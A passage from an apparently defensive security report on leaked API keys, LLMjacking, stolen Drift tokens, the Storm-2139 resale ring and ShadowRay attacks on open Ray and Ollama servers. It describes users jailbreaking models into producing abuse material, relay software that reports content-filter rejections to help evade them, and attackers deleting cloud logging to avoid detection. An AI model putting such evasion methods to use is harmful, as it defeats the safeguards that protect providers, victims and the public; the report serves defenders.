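| Websites, OpenAI keys only | Demir and colleagues | 1,037 | 181 (17%) |
| Websites, AWS keys only | Demir and colleagues | 1,515 | 283 (19%) |
| Open GitLab servers | GitGuardian | 57,000 | 12% |
| Open container registries | GitGuardian | 23,000 | 15% |
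| Settings files for language model tools | GitGuardian | 24,008 | 2,117 (9%) |

The 0.09% in the first row is low mainly because nearly all the GitHub candidates were not actually keys. The OpenAI and AWS candidates had the right format, and Demir and colleagues attribute most of the failures to owners who had already revoked or replaced the keys. Some of those keys may have been stolen and used before then. The totals for valid credentials are minimums, since the researchers checked 14 services out of the 557 types of credential their scanner had flagged.

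Keys that still work a few weeks after leaking can keep working for years. When GitGuardian retested in January 2026 the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked. On the websites, a working key had been visible for 12 months on average.

Leaked keys can keep working because people remove them from view without revoking them. Demir and colleagues emailed the affected organisations and then checked the keys every day. After two weeks, half of the exposed keys had gone from the websites, but the number of working keys had dropped by only 26%. OpenAI keys disappeared from pages especially quickly, but many of their owners did not revoke them. Archives and search engines may keep a copy of the old page, and anyone who collected the key earlier may still have it. Revoking a key can break every program that uses it, and the owner may not know which programs those are.

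### How quickly strangers try a leaked key

Researchers have measured key theft by publishing decoy keys that record every use. The decoys either do nothing or have permissions so narrow that a thief can do little with them.

For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put an AWS key in each of 75 GitHub repositories and made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. The earliest use of a key came after 6 minutes, and most first uses came at around 8 minutes. Outsiders used the keys 139 times, including 38 times after the repository had gone private again. Codatus is building a paid product that warns about changes like these, but the details it published show that most of the activity was shallow. A single operation made 126 of the uses and only checked that the keys worked, while one visitor tried to list the account's machines and databases.

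GitHub's scanner reported the keys to AWS, which automatically restricted them after 4.5 to 9 hours. That is faster than most companies react, but a key with wide permissions would have been fully usable in the meantime.

In other experiments on GitHub, people also tried leaked credentials within minutes. According to ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds*, the security company Cybenari saw a stranger use a leaked token after 127 seconds. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra describes how the security company Entro left working AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The first attempt to use a key came 17 minutes after publication on average, and the fastest came after 9. Some intruders checked which AI models the account could use before trying to run them, which suggests that access to hosted models is now part of a stolen cloud key's value.

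How soon someone tries a leaked key can depend on where it leaked. Pack (2024), in *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, put one decoy key on GitHub and another in the code of a shopping website. Somebody tested the GitHub key within minutes, while the one on the website went untested for three days. Nearly all of the attempts on the GitHub key came from one company, so some of those who try leaked keys may be researchers or security firms. A decoy also records only the use of a key, so it can't detect a thief who copies the key and waits.

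*Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that most attackers who took a key placed on exposed AI infrastructure tested it in under 90 seconds. This time is measured from when the attacker collected the key, while the GitHub experiments measure from publication, so the figures can't be compared directly. The data also covers only five days on one deployment.

### Malware and phishing

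A key that has never appeared in public can still be stolen from a laptop. Login-stealing malware, often called an infostealer, searches a computer for saved passwords, browser cookies and key files, and sends copies to its operator. The malware may need to run only once, and the owner's logins keep working afterward.

In late 2025 an attack called Shai-Hulud 2 spread such code through npm, which distributes JavaScript packages. GitGuardian analysed the data the attack had collected from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine, since tools copy keys into their own settings and caches, so deleting the one file a developer remembers would usually have left other copies. Automated build systems, like the one that holds Brackwater's key for writing to the container registry, made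 up 59% of the machines.

A phishing message could lead an engineer at Brackwater to type a password into a fake sign-in page for the hosted model service. If the account has no second factor, the attacker can then sign in and create a new API key. Changing the password afterwards may not cancel that key, and it may go unnoticed in a list of a dozen keys with vague names.

Some phishing gives attackers access to an account without the password. Krebs on Security (2025) describes a campaign in which callers persuaded employees to connect a malicious application to their company's account at Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. The campaign led to data breaches and extortion at companies including Adidas, Allianz Life and Qantas, and the attackers also got into a Salesforce account belonging to Google. A passkey offers little protection because the employee who approves the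 connection has usually signed in on the real site. These attackers were after customer records, but a connected application can reach whatever its permissions cover, which could include an AI service.

### The theft of tokens from Salesloft's Drift

Attackers can steal a company's credentials from a supplier that holds them. Salesloft, a US sales software company, makes Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. To pass those conversations to each customer's other services, Drift held OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside an account at another without the account's password. In August 2025 thieves used tokens taken from Salesloft to copy data from hundreds of its customers.

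According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, Salesloft's investigation found that an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June, downloaded code from several repositories and added a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. Salesloft had not explained how the intruder entered either system.

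From 8 August the thieves used the tokens to export records from customers' Salesforce accounts. In Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judge that the main aim was to collect more credentials. The thieves searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

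Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and delivery services for websites, published a timeline of its case. The intruder logged into Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August with the credential that Drift used, so the login appeared to Salesforce to come from an application Cloudflare had approved. They spent parts of the next two days learning how the records were organised. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs.

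Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August. That day's public notice mentioned a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but Krebs on Security points out that it did not mention stolen tokens. Cloudflare learned on 23 August, six days after the export, that it was a victim. It then searched the copied support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted into their messages. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

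Those customers may never have heard of Drift. If an engineer at Brackwater had pasted a Cloudflare token into a support message, the thieves would have found it in Cloudflare's Salesforce records, which they opened with a token from Salesloft. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) describes the incident as a chain in which Drift's security depended on that of Salesloft's AWS environment, which in turn depended on that of Salesloft's GitHub account.

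On 28 August Google widened its warning to every token stored in Drift or connected to it. Krebs on Security reported that the stolen tokens included ones for OpenAI, Microsoft Azure, Amazon S3 and Slack. Larsen and colleagues also confirmed that the thieves had read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google and Cloudflare describe misuse of Salesforce records and email, so it remains unclear whether anyone used the OpenAI tokens to run models.

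Salesloft replaced the OAuth credentials that it managed centrally. Customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke that key themselves at the service that issued it.

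## What attackers do with a stolen key to hosted models

A thief who copies the API key from a Brackwater notebook can run large language models (LLMs) at Brackwater's expense. Security researchers call this use of stolen credentials LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

### The first documented case

The cloud security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024, when it published the first known case. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) traced the intrusion to a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. The version had a flaw catalogued in 2021. The intruders got in through the flaw, copied cloud credentials, and used them in an AWS account to look for Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock.

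Sysdig also found the script that was sending the requests. It could test credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure, Google's Vertex AI, Mistral and the voice company ElevenLabs. The script checked what each credential could do and how much usage the account allowed, without sending the models any real questions.

The script also referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program whose name appeared in some of the attack's requests. A reverse proxy is a relay that takes users' requests, attaches a key from its own pool, forwards them to the AI company and passes back the answers. An operator can therefore sell access to many stolen accounts without showing buyers the keys. Brucato inferred from the relay that the intruders meant to resell access, although Sysdig did not observe a sale.

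### Signs in the cloud logs

AWS logs activity in each account with CloudTrail, which records the time, identity, network address and region of every request to a model, along with the program that sent it and any error. In the Sysdig case, the intruders sent requests that were bound to fail, because the type of error showed whether the credential could use the model. They did this only in regions where AWS offered Bedrock. They also looked up the account's settings for recording prompts, which an ordinary application has little reason to do.

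CloudTrail does not record prompts or answers. An account owner has to switch on a separate log for those, and according to Krebs on Security (2024), none of the AWS customers whose cases the security company Permiso investigated had done so. They knew that somebody had used their models but not for what. Ian Ahl of Permiso told Krebs that some thieves check for this log and avoid accounts that have it on.

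Other attackers delete the logging settings, as Sysdig saw later in 2024. CloudTrail still records this, so the deletion makes a good trigger for an alarm, especially since Brackwater's two engineers might change those settings only once a year.

### How a bill could reach $46,000 a day

Brucato calculated a worst case from the price of Claude 2 and the speed at which an account could use it. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and output tokens (the text a model writes) cost more than input tokens (the text it reads). A quota limits how many tokens an account can use each minute. The calculation runs as follows:

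1. Claude 2 cost $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens, an average of $0.016.
2. The quota was 500,000 tokens a minute, so a thief could spend 500 × $0.016 = $8 a minute.
3. A day has 1,440 minutes, which makes $11,520.
4. A thief who did the same in four AWS regions would spend $46,080.

Using the average price assumes half the tokens are output. The total would be $69,120 if all of them were output and $23,040 if all were input. The total for long chats is closer to the lower figure, because chat software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message.

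Prices and quotas have both risen since. AWS now allows 5,000,000 tokens a minute by default for Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times the limit in Brucato's calculation, according to *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026). The price-comparison site LLM Reference lists Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens on Bedrock. The right-hand column below assumes Fable 5.1 has the same default quota as Sonnet 4.5.

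| Step | Claude 2 (May 2024) | Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a minute in one region | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Average price per million tokens | $16 | $30 |
| Cost a minute | $8 | $150 |
| Cost a day in one region | $11,520 | $216,000 |
| Cost a day in four regions | $46,080 | $864,000 |

The newer figures are probably too high. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*, input and output tokens draw on a single quota, and output tokens count against it at a rate that depends on the model. Suppose an output token uses five times as much quota as an input token and has five times the price. Each million tokens of quota then costs $10, whether used for input or output. The ceiling drops to $50 a minute, or $72,000 a day in one region. In four regions it is $288,000 a day, about six times Brucato's estimate.

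### Why most losses are smaller

Researchers at Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key on GitHub and switched on prompt logging. Within minutes somebody had connected the key to a service selling sexual role-play with chatbots. Over two days the service made more than 75,000 successful requests, which accounted for most of Permiso's $3,500 bill. The bill averaged $1,750 a day, about 4% of Brucato's ceiling, and less than five cents a request.

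Many accounts cannot reach the ceiling because AWS gives them much less than the default quota. AWS may consider past usage when it sets an account's limit. A customer complained on AWS's help forum, in *New account stuck at 0 TPM RPM for all Bedrock models*, that the new account's limit for Claude Haiku 4.5 was zero, against a default of 5,000,000 tokens a minute. Ziva, a company running a small online service on Bedrock, reported in May 2026 that AWS allowed it 10 requests a minute for the same model, against a default of 10,000. A thief with Ziva's key could send at most 14,400 requests a day to that model, which would cost about $670 at Permiso's cost per request.

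Low usage quotas annoy customers, but they also cap the damage from a stolen key. This protection weakens as a company grows, because providers raise quotas for heavy users, and a thief who steals the company's key gets the higher quota too.

Losses also depend on how soon someone stops the thief. At $72,000 a day, a thief would run up between $13,500 and $27,000 in the 4.5 to 9 hours that AWS took to restrict Codatus's decoy keys. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who opened a bill in April 2026 and found $25,000 of usage he had not authorised, and an organisation that owed nearly $1 million before it discovered and contained the fraud. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security, and does not name either victim or say how long either theft lasted.

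### Models the owner had not switched on

In 2024, AWS customers had to request access to a model before they could use it, and approval was often automatic. Brucato warned that this requirement would only slow attackers down. By September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that intruders were using stolen credentials to request access themselves. In one logged case, AWS granted it. An owner who had enabled only a cheap model could therefore receive a bill for an expensive one. Requesting access takes more permissions than running a model, so an attacker can't do it with an API key that can only send prompts.

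Sysdig estimated that a thief using Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most expensive models, could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. It based this figure on its earlier maximum estimate, multiplied by two to three, and not on a victim's bill. Sysdig observed the request counts directly. The attackers it monitored usually made a few hundred requests a day, but in July 2024, 61,000 of the more than 85,000 requests it recorded came within three hours on 11 July. A victim who checks spending once a day would learn of such a burst after it had ended.

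### Who uses the stolen access

Some intruders did not check whether prompt logging was on, so Sysdig could read their prompts. About 95% were role-play, mostly sexual. English accounted for 80% of the prompts and Korean for 10%. One person sent Claude a picture of a puzzle and asked for help getting a perfect score. Stolen keys appeal to role-players because role-play with a good model is expensive. Each session involves many messages, and the popular role-play programs require users to supply their own key.

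Ahl told Krebs on Security that sellers offer a chat service, charge subscribers for it and run their chats on someone else's account. Most of the conversations run with Permiso's key were legal sexual fantasy, but some depicted child sexual abuse, which the models are supposed to refuse. The users got past the refusals with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its rules. Permiso suspected that one role-play platform was connected to the activity. The platform denied this and said it runs its own models on its own machines.

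Some people use stolen keys because they cannot buy access legally. Sysdig found a Russian-language prompt about a student's final project, a chatbot that shows pupils their timetables and grades, and traced it to a university in Russia. Amazon and Microsoft restrict their services there because of sanctions, and the student appears to have used stolen AWS credentials through a bot hosted abroad. Sysdig says the buyers also include people whom an AI company has banned. Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China use illicit access to get around regional blocks on American models.

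These buyers have little interest in Brackwater's data and may not know whose account they are using. The type of buyer matters to the owner mainly for estimating the loss. A student with a final project costs a few dollars, while a service with hundreds of subscribers can use the whole quota and leave the owner's application without a working model.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented resale operation is the one Microsoft took to court. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using customers' Azure OpenAI keys to generate images that its rules forbid. In December 2024, it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. In February 2025, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The account below is Microsoft's, as set out in the civil suit.

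Some members of Storm-2139 wrote the software, others ran it and supplied it to customers at different prices, and the customers used it to make images. A customer typed a description into a program called de3u, which sent it to a relay. The relay added a stolen key, passed the request to Azure, saved the finished image on a rented AWS machine and sent it back to the customer. The software also reported when Azure's content filters had rejected a description, which helped the group learn to get around them. Members generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

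The keys came from several Microsoft customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft said in the complaint that it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained them all. In a blog post published the same day, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the company wrote more confidently that members of the network had collected exposed credentials from public sources. Some keys may have come from public sources and others from elsewhere, and at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in stolen data.

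The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. Members then turned on each other, and some posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame someone else. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users. That figure is unconfirmed, and the email's author may have had reasons to exaggerate.

Microsoft said in 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and elsewhere. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists its cases up to June 2026, records the seizure but no arrests. It mentions prison sentences in an unrelated phishing case. The seizure probably hurt this group more than it hurt the trade as a whole, since other operators can still run the open-source relay software that the first LLMjackers used.

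### The resale market in 2026

By 2026 security companies were describing a mature black market in access to hosted models. In February, Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, concluded for Sysdig that criminals had commercialised the practice. Much of the evidence comes from Pillar Security, whose researchers set up decoy AI servers and watched who connected. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, linked some of the connections to silver.inc, a website that offered access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price. The site advertised on Discord and Telegram and took PayPal and cryptocurrency. Machines tied to the site tested the decoys two to eight hours after other machines had found them by scanning the internet.

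The investigation is good evidence of organised resale, but it does not concern stolen keys. Pillar's decoys imitated servers that their owners had left open without a login, so visitors needed no credential. The 35,000 attack sessions recorded over 40 days also cover more than silver.inc, since Cohen and Fogel attribute them to several attackers. Security companies now use "LLMjacking" for both attacks that use open servers and those that use stolen keys, so it is hard to tell from the totals how much of the trade depends on either.

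Kirk's report covers Okta's August 2026 analysis of a file, posted on Telegram, of data that login-stealing malware had taken from 5,871 computers. The file contained thousands of session tokens that still worked for large technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. A thief can use session tokens like stolen session cookies. Sellers on criminal forums advertise them together with programs that check whether they still work, much like the script in the 2024 case.

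Kirk also found sellers whose cheap access came from free trials. One, called Poison Claude, collected the $100 credits that AWS gives new customers and used them to run its buyers' prompts. A mistake by its operators revealed nearly 900 active users. At an AI video company that offered free trials, Okta counted more than 105,000 attempted sign-ups in a month from only 251 network addresses. In these schemes the provider loses money and no customer receives a surprise bill, so a low price on a forum is weak evidence that someone's key has leaked.

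Kirk reports discounts of 70% to 90% on subscription prices. Sellers can afford them because they pay almost nothing for what they sell. At a 60% discount, a million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.1 would cost a buyer $20 instead of $50, and nearly all of the $20 would be profit. The relay's operator can also keep a copy of every prompt the buyer sends, as Microsoft says the Storm-2139 relay did.

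### Attack tools that run on other people's models

In June 2026 Sysdig saw someone use another party's model to develop a hacking tool. Clark (2026) reports in *LLMjacking evolved* that the tool sent the model one task at a time. The model identified the software on a target, matched it to known flaws, wrote code to test them and searched captured files for passwords. The tool's author added and rewrote stages during a first session of about eight and a half hours.

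Here too, the author had no stolen key. The model ran in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. Every target was on a private network, and some were practice applications that the author had apparently built. Clark accepts that the tool may have a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission was still theft. The case shows that free access to models can support the development of attack tools, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked a real victim this way.

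A stolen key would have served the same purpose. The tool requested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by name from the open server, which could not have had them. This suggests that its developer had built it to work with paid services too. A November 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre included illicitly resold model access among the resources of attackers who use AI. Kirk points out that the attacker also benefits because investigators who trace the model's use arrive at the account owner. Brackwater, for example, might first learn from the police that its key had been stolen.

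### What the providers do about it

When a key leaks, AWS restricts it and alerts the owner. After Permiso leaked its key in 2024, the restrictions blocked the creation of new machines and accounts but did not cover Bedrock, so the chat service kept running. AWS added Bedrock to the restrictions around the time Krebs on Security asked about it. AWS objected that Permiso had published the key on purpose and ignored the warnings, and said that it had later restricted the account further and stopped the abuse. The objection is partly fair, but busy owners also miss warnings.

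This quarantine depends on AWS finding the key in public. The credentials in the 2024 Laravel case came from a compromised system, and the ones in Okta's file came from infected computers, so AWS might never see either kind online. The theft would then have to be detected from how the account is used. AWS offers GuardDuty, which looks for suspicious account activity, and billing alarms, which notify the owner of unusual spending. An alarm only sends a message, so the thief can keep using the key until someone reads the message and revokes the key.

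Microsoft uses automated classifiers to check Azure OpenAI use for harmful content and patterns of abuse. Employees can review what the classifiers flag, and Microsoft emails the customer when it confirms a problem. It normally stores prompts and results for up to 30 days for these checks. If the abuse continues, Microsoft can suspend the customer, so a company that ignores the emails may lose access because of a thief's actions. Anthropic told Krebs on Security that it was working to make its models harder to jailbreak and that it used advice from Thorn, a child safety organisation, to improve its classifiers. Such filters catch forbidden content but not theft itself, so they would not stop someone from using a stolen key to write a student's final project.

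Kirk recommends two limits that work regardless of what the thief requests. A usage cap on each key limits the possible loss, and a list of permitted network addresses prevents the key from being used elsewhere. Both would suit Brackwater's web application, which sends a predictable number of letters from a known address. They are less suitable for data scientists, who work from home and sometimes run large experiments. Separate keys would at least let Brackwater set a low cap for the application and a higher one for the experiments.

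Account owners also need to set up spending alerts carefully. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, charges for that model appear on the bill under the model's provider, not under Amazon Bedrock. If Brackwater had set an alert only on its Bedrock spending, a thief could run Claude Fable 5 all weekend without triggering it.

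## Machine learning services left open to the internet

Attackers sometimes need no credentials because an operator has left a service open to the internet. The hacking tool that Sysdig observed in June 2026 relied on a model on an open Ollama server. Operators can leave almost any part of a machine learning system open, including the clusters that train models and the registries that store containers.

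### How a service ends up open

A program that accepts network connections listens on particular addresses. If it listens only on the loopback address, which a computer uses to talk to itself, it accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections through every network the machine belongs to. Engineers often have a good reason to choose this setting, since the machines in a training cluster have to reach each other.

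Engineers sometimes expose a service to the internet without choosing to. The security company Oligo Security found that many ready-made templates for installing Ray in the cloud started its dashboard on 0.0.0.0. Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, encouraged the same setting. Ollama, by contrast, starts on the loopback address, and a single change of setting exposes it, according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*.

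A cloud firewall usually blocks outside connections until somebody adds a rule to admit them. Suppose a data scientist at Brackwater wants to watch a training run from home. The rule must specify which addresses to admit, and her home address changes every few weeks. She chooses "anywhere", which works the first time, and plans to remove the rule on Monday.

Her rule would do little harm if the dashboard asked strangers to log in, and many of these tools don't. The security company Intruder surveyed AI services on the internet, and its results show how much the default matters. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, reports that 24 of more than 12,000 reachable Open WebUI servers had no login. Of more than 5,200 reachable Ollama servers, 1,652 had none. Open WebUI is a chat page for self-hosted models, and it asks users to sign in unless the operator switches that off. Ollama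 has no login of its own, so an operator who wants one has to put another program in front of it. (The survey also found open control panels for building AI agents.)

### What a visitor can do

Anyone who reaches an open notebook can run code with access to the same files and machine role as the data scientist who owns the notebook. An open cluster dashboard lets a visitor run code on many machines. It may also show the history of past jobs, and Oligo found that the commands in these histories could contain secrets from production systems.

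An experiment tracker holds the settings and results of every training run, and teams often attach datasets and finished models. It doesn't usually run code, but a visitor who can change its records could replace a model that the company later deploys.

A visitor to an open inference server can mostly just run its models, at the owner's expense. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) describes servers that list every model they hold, with exact sizes, and run any of them on request. Some held more than 30 models, and others had private models that had taken months to train. If Brackwater had chosen Ollama for its claims model, a stranger could have run the model without logging in.

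Over 48% of the Ollama servers SentinelOne studied advertised that their models could call tools, such as a program that runs code or queries a database. SentinelOne rates the combination of tools and open access as the most severe risk it found. However, the advertised label only means that a model can write a request for a tool, not that anybody has connected one, so the share of open servers through which a stranger could act on other systems is probably well below 48%.

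### ShadowRay

In late 2023, Bishop Fox, Protect AI and Sierra Haex reported five weaknesses in Ray to Anyscale, the company that develops it. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, which was that Ray's job service ran programs without checking who had sent them. The fifth is listed as CVE-2023-48022, a number that identifies it as a publicly reported software flaw.

Attackers were apparently using the job service before the report became public. The oldest trace Oligo found on a compromised cluster dates from 5 September 2023, and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gives the report's publication date as 28 November. Oligo disclosed the attacks on 26 March 2024, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. Oligo named them ShadowRay and described them as the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through weaknesses in AI infrastructure.

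The attackers connected to a dashboard that was open to the internet and submitted a job, as a data scientist would. Some jobs opened a connection back to the attackers that let them run commands on the machine. Others installed programs that mine cryptocurrency on the GPUs. One attacker had ranked 148th among 3,216 miners in a shared mining pool.

Oligo's list of compromised credentials is long, but the evidence for theft varies. The job histories record attackers copying files of password hashes, scrambled passwords that a thief can try to guess. For most of the others, Oligo found the credential on a machine that attackers controlled, or could have controlled, and explained what a thief could do with it:

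- Database passwords would let an attacker copy entire production databases, and in some cases change or encrypt them.
- Private login keys opened other machines, in one case every machine in an AWS cluster.
- Tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe would let an attacker spend the victim's credit, read its messages or drain its payment account.
- Hugging Face tokens gave access to private models and permission to replace them.
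- Many clusters ran with high privileges, and some could reach the victim's cloud account or had administrator rights over its Kubernetes system.

An open cluster is therefore also a source of stolen keys for hosted models. Oligo reported the OpenAI tokens it found to OpenAI, but could not know whether anyone had already copied them.

Oligo also estimated that the machines and computing power the attackers might have controlled were worth almost a billion dollars. It noted that a single GPU machine on AWS could cost up to $858,480 a year. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,200 machines for a year. The estimate does not measure the victims' losses.

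MITRE's ATT&CK entry on the campaign, *ShadowRay* (2024), lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors. It dates the last sighting to March 2024, the month Oligo published its report, but attackers returned later that year.

### Whether an open job service is a flaw

Anyscale bases its case on Ray's purpose and on the rule in Ray's security documentation that operators must isolate clusters themselves. It regarded the lack of a login as known technical debt and intended to add one eventually, but the work was complex and might break existing programs. When Oligo reported the attacks, Anyscale attributed them to "misconfigured" clusters and pointed out that its paid service required a login.

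Oligo accepts that Ray is safe on a closed network but objects that people don't run it that way, partly because the templates and guides steered them toward 0.0.0.0. The industry experts Oligo spoke to had not known that the dashboard included a job service. The disputed label made things worse because many scanning tools skip disputed flaws, so a company could run an open cluster and get a clean security report. The CVE programme doesn't decide who is right when it marks a flaw as disputed. OSV, Google's database of open-source flaws, had no entry for the Ray flaw at the time but now has one, still marked disputed.

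Anyscale is right that Ray would be useless if a patch stopped it from running submitted code, but critics were asking for a check on who submits the code, which Anyscale could add without changing what Ray does. The OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) classed the attacks as an AI incident because researchers had confirmed harm, regardless of Anyscale's view of the flaw.

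In response to the attacks, Anyscale released a program that tests whether a cluster's ports (the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections) are open to the internet. Anyscale acknowledged that the program can miss an exposed cluster if a firewall forwards traffic from another outside port to the one tested. The program also can't tell whether the service behind an open port requires a login, so a warning doesn't prove that the cluster is vulnerable.

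### ShadowRay 2.0

In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign that used the same opening. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributes it mainly to attackers who called themselves IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024.

The attackers first sent a test job to find out which clusters would run their code. They then used Ray's scheduler, which distributes work across a cluster, to install mining software on every machine. Compromised clusters searched for other open clusters and attacked them, so the campaign could spread by itself. Other criminals had found the same victims, and the groups shut down each other's miners. Comments left in the attackers' code suggest that a language model wrote much of it.

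Some of the compromised clusters had more than a thousand machines, and one would cost over $3 million a year to rent. On some clusters, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while the miners were using them, so an owner who checked only the dashboard would have missed the mining.

The evidence of stolen credentials is firmer in this case. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, the attackers took database passwords from the settings of running jobs, and the passwords gave full control of a database used by a live application. The machines also held cloud credentials and other tokens. On one server the attackers could reach a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets, though the report doesn't establish that they copied it. They also had a tool for knocking websites offline, and its targets suggest they aimed it at rival mining operations.

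The attackers hosted their malware on code-sharing sites. GitLab removed their account on 5 November after Oligo reported it, and by 10 November they were using GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours. The removals interrupted the supply of malware but did not secure the exposed clusters, which only the owners could do.

### What Ray's developers changed

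Three days after Oligo's report, Saglam announced the shared-token login on behalf of Anyscale, calling it "a missing layer" in Ray's security. Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November, added the login and fixed CVE-2025-62593, a separate flaw that let a malicious web page run code on a developer's computer.

The login was off unless the operator turned it on. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues software flaws, recorded this default as a new flaw with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The login was still optional in August 2026, when Saglam (2026) wrote in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that Anyscale was working to turn it on by default.

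According to Ray's documentation, Ray turns on its login by default in two steps. Version 2.59 turns it on for clusters that run on a single machine. However, if an operator starts a cluster's main machine by hand and no token exists yet, Ray starts without a login and prints a warning. Version 2.61 extends the login to every cluster, and the main machine will not start without a token unless the operator has explicitly opted out.

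That would answer the critics' main complaint for anyone who upgrades. It won't help a data scientist who copies an old template or a container built in 2024, and Saglam advises checking such templates and containers for old versions. The token is also long-lived. Ray stores it in plain text, and sends it over the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption.

### Counting open servers

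Scanning companies can find servers that answer connections far more easily than they can find out what happens after a connection. A server is reachable if it answers from the internet, and unauthenticated if it then carries out requests without requiring credentials. Showing that someone has attacked it requires evidence from the server itself. Headlines tend to conflate reachable, unauthenticated and attacked servers.

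Published counts of compromised or exposed Ray systems vary widely. Oligo's first report cites thousands of compromised servers in its headline and hundreds of compromised clusters in its text. Both may be true, because a cluster contains many machines. Two days later, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 exposed dashboards worldwide.

In their 2025 report, Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed Ray servers at over 200,000 in one place and more than 230,000 in another, using data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They add that only "a portion" were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised and that some were decoys. They also write that many of the exposed servers belong to start-ups and research labs. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* turned this into a claim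 that attackers had compromised many servers belonging to such organisations. Neither report gives the number of servers attacked.

Decoys may also account for some of the rise from a few thousand to 200,000. ShadowRay made Ray well known among security researchers, who then had good reason to set up fake open clusters, and nobody has published how many of the 200,000 are real.

Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that a one-day snapshot in September 2025 found 21,100 open Ollama servers. More than half were in a single Amazon network, where most machines offered 49 or more services at once. An ordinary server doesn't do that, but a decoy built to attract every kind of attacker might. Censys removed machines with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. It then asked each remaining server two harmless questions, including "What is your purpose?", and about 1,500 answered at least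 one.

The best estimate is that a stranger could have used at least those 1,500 servers that day, about 7% of the original count. The number is a minimum because slow machines might have failed to reply in time. Over a quarter of the Ollama servers were not on the program's usual port. Censys suspects that some owners changed the port to hide their servers, which doesn't work against a scanner that checks every port.

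Counts of open servers can rise over time partly because scanners get better at detecting them. In September 2025, Cisco's Talos team found 1,139 open Ollama servers through a Shodan search. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack (2026) repeated the search in April 2026 and found over 25,000. insecurestack acknowledges that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but argues that this can't explain a 22-fold rise. Better recognition may still explain much of the rise, since Censys had already found 21,100 servers in September 2025.

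The largest count comes from SentinelOne, which worked with Censys and recorded 175,108 different Ollama servers over 293 days. It saw 36% of them only once. More than half were on telecom networks, which include home internet connections. A home connection's address can change, so the total may count one computer several times. About 23,000 servers that appeared consistently accounted for most of the observations.

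Intruder found that about a third of Ollama servers lacked a login, but the share among all Ollama servers may be higher. Intruder drew its sample from certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for encryption (The Hacker News, 2026). These logs wouldn't include a server that somebody started in a hurry, with no domain name or certificate.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
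|---|---|---|---|
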